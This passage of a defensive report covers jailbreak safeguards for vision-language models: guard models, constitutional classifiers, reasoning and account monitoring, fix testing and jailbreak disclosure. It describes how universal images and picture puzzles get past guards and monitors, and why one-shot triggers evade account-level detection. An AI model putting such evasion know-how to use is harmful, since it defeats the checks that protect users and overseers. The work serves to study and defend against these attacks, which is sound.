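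The overall refusal rate can hide this. On InternVL3-8B, the model or the guard stopped all 100 picture requests when the guard could read images, and 91 when it could read only text. The image-reading guard blocked 99 of the 100. The text-only guard blocked none, and the model refused all 91 itself, so the guard would not stop these requests if an attack weakened the model's refusals. Evaluators can separate guard blocks from model refusals without further tests, because a guard replaces the answer with a fixed message that they can count.

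Evaluators also have to give the guard exactly what it would receive in deployment. When Zhang, Guan and colleagues disguised requests as text puzzles, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 out of 100. When they gave it the original request behind each puzzle, which no deployed guard could have, it blocked 98.

A text-only guard may be more useful against a universal image than these results suggest. The guard doesn't process the image, so it should block a typed request about as often as it would with no picture. Some attacks also change the text, though, so the guard needs testing with each attack's full input.

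Some guards can read images. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes Llama Guard 4 as accepting mixed text and images. But according to *ProGuard* (2025), the harm categories and training data of such guards are still skewed towards text, so a guard may accept images and still judge them less well than text.

Developers' documents only partly describe what deployed filters cover. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* describes a monitor that checks all text and images sent to the image-generation tool, as well as the finished image. For VLMs that answer in text, which are a different product, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the largest model, Sol, gave safe answers to between 97.5% and 99.9% of disallowed image-and-text inputs in four categories, including hate and self-harm. Those tests exclude the production safeguards and don't cover biology or cyberattacks, the areas with the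 most elaborate monitoring. The card describes a monitor that scans "messages in the conversation", but it is unclear whether this includes attached images.

Timm and colleagues recommend that filters also check text extracted from images. That would directly address FigStep, but it wouldn't help against an optimised image that contains no legible words.

### Filters that check the answer

A filter on the answer doesn't have to recognise the trigger, because the answer must contain the harmful information to be useful, whether the attacker used one image or a thousand. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check both the request and the answer. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples based on written rules about what the model may help with. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

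Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request while the model is generating the answer. This helps when the answer looks harmless by itself. To reduce computation, they then added a first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier. In the final version, this stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal signals.

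The researchers paid people to look for universal jailbreaks on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table counts "high-risk" jailbreaks, which got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing (first row = 100) |
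|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computing is clearer than the gain in robustness. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would be expected to produce about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Still, in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, nobody found a jailbreak that got the final system to answer all eight questions in that much detail. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks of the two-stage system without a probe, using automated tools and substantial effort.

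These results don't separate images from text, so they can't show which kind of image trigger is harder to stop. The probe most needs testing on images, because the picture also influences the signals it reads, and an optimised image may produce signals unlike those in the probe's training data. The classifiers cover only the subjects in their rules, so they wouldn't block hate speech, which several universal images cause models to produce.

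### Watching the reasoning and the account

Timm and colleagues also recommend monitoring the model's reasoning, because signs of harmful compliance can appear there before the model answers. Monitoring should help most with picture puzzles, where the model has to work out the hidden request and may write it down in plain words. With a universal image, the request is usually in plain text from the start. No published comparison measures this difference.

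GPT-5.6 has several layers of real-time safeguards. In the two largest versions, classifiers monitor the model's internal signals and can pause an answer while a second system checks it. A fast classifier also detects conversations about biology or cyberattacks and passes them to a slower model that determines whether to block them. OpenAI found that this two-tier system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases on deliberately difficult test sets.

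A reused trigger can make such figures misleading. If a monitor misses 19.4% of harmful cyber exchanges and its misses are independent, an attacker has a 0.03% chance of getting five in a row past it. But a universal jailbreak that gets past the monitor once may do so every time, because each attempt exploits the same weakness. Evaluators should therefore measure how often the monitor catches each trigger, as well as its average over many different attacks.

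Account-level monitoring is more useful against per-query attacks that search on the live model. OpenAI sends accounts that pass set risk thresholds to further automated review and sometimes to human review, and it can restrict or ban them. Repeated attempts are one of the signals it uses, and Best-of-N or a 15-step search makes many attempts. A finished universal image may need only one attempt per request, so each account that uses it can look normal. If 200 accounts each send the same image five times, the service can detect the repetition across accounts only by comparing their images. A drawn picture that works on the first try produces neither repeated attempts nor a repeated image, so the service has to interpret the picture or check the answer.

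### A before-and-after test

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 include a before-and-after result for one universal jailbreak. On a set of cybersecurity tasks, the model succeeded 83.0% of the time with the jailbreak and no blocking. With the original safeguards, the rate was 10.0%, and after further changes it was 0%. That shows the fix worked on that jailbreak. It doesn't show how hard the next one would be to find, and the UK AI Security Institute kept finding others. (Its testers had more help than a real attacker would, including the exact wording of the monitor's policy and live feedback from the classifiers.)

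A defender should therefore test the old trigger, a newly made one and a per-query attack, all on the same held-out requests. Here is an invented result:

| Attack | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original universal image | 70% | 0% |
| New universal image, same search budget | 70% | 65% |
| Per-query attack | 80% | 78% |

The other two rows show that the fix blocked the original image but left the weakness that image exploited almost unchanged. Someone who tested only the original image would wrongly conclude that the fix had solved the problem. Testers have to search for the new image on the fixed system, or on a surrogate if that is all the attacker would have.

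The same test needs harmless inputs, because a service that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. WildGuard blocked all 100 typed harmful requests, but it also blocked 13 of 100 ordinary harmless ones and 78 of 100 harmless ones written to look suspicious. Harmless images should include photographs, screenshots, scanned documents and noisy or heavily compressed pictures, since a fix aimed at FigStep or at optimised noise is most likely to cause false refusals on those. The sample must be large, because zero false refusals among 100 images is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 images.

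Attackers can also cause false refusals deliberately. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) studies attacks that make multimodal guards reject harmless requests. A defender should check whether a new filter has made these attacks easier.

The remaining measurement is the cost of replacing a blocked trigger. If one search costs $s$ and a share $p_s$ of searches produce a usable trigger, the expected replacement cost is $s/p_s$. If the defender blocks each trigger after $N_d$ requests, the attacker's cost per success is

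$$\frac{s/(p_s N_d) + m}{p_u},$$

with $m$ and $p_u$ as the marginal cost and success rate from the earlier cost model. In that model's main example, a defender who blocks every new trigger within 27 requests removes its cost advantage over a per-query search.

Making the search less reliable can have the same effect. In that example, if only one search in four works and the defender takes 100 requests to block each trigger, the attacker spends 68 per success, slightly more than the 62.50 for the per-query search. Neither measure affects an attacker who can draw a working picture for almost nothing.

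If 20 replacement searches all fail, the defender can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of such searches would succeed, so an attacker should expect to need at least seven. This estimate applies only to the search method tested, so an expert should also try to find a replacement by hand.

### Disclosing a reusable trigger

A universal image is more dangerous to publish than a description of a per-query search, because readers can use the image without running a search. A recipe like FigStep's is nearly as easy to use.

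The universal image is also unusually useful to a developer, who can fingerprint it, test it on every model and add it to the training data. The finder therefore has good reason to send the developer the file and keep it out of the public report. For a per-query method, the developer needs the procedure, not just a few example images, to generate new examples and test whether a fix covers them.

Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave argued in AI Frontiers in August 2026 that researchers often have no safe way to make such a report. OpenAI and Anthropic ran bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, but participants had to sign broad confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement barred them from disclosing jailbreaks, even resolved ones, without its consent. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October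 2025, Barton-Cooper sent evidence of a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address and received only an automated reply.

Confidentiality is a bigger problem when the trigger works on several developers' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second developer, so one company could fix its model while the same trigger kept working on another's. They consider Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 a better approach because it requires no such agreement and lets researchers report the jailbreak to other affected companies.

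They propose an independent clearinghouse, similar to the one that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It would grade each jailbreak on a common scale, notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once, and help the finder publish after a limited embargo that allows time for a fix. Under their suggested agreements, researchers would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but could describe the work in general terms. It would make sense to keep a universal image file confidential too, like a full prompt, and publish only its success rates, the models affected and how long each developer took to fix the flaw.

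Timm and colleagues disclosed their text jailbreaks in a similar order. They gave developers the unredacted report first, then published a redacted version and offered the full one on request to governments, safety institutes, developers and established researchers.

Embargoes work less well for open models, because a fix doesn't reach the copies that people have already downloaded. For these models, the file should stay private after the embargo ends.
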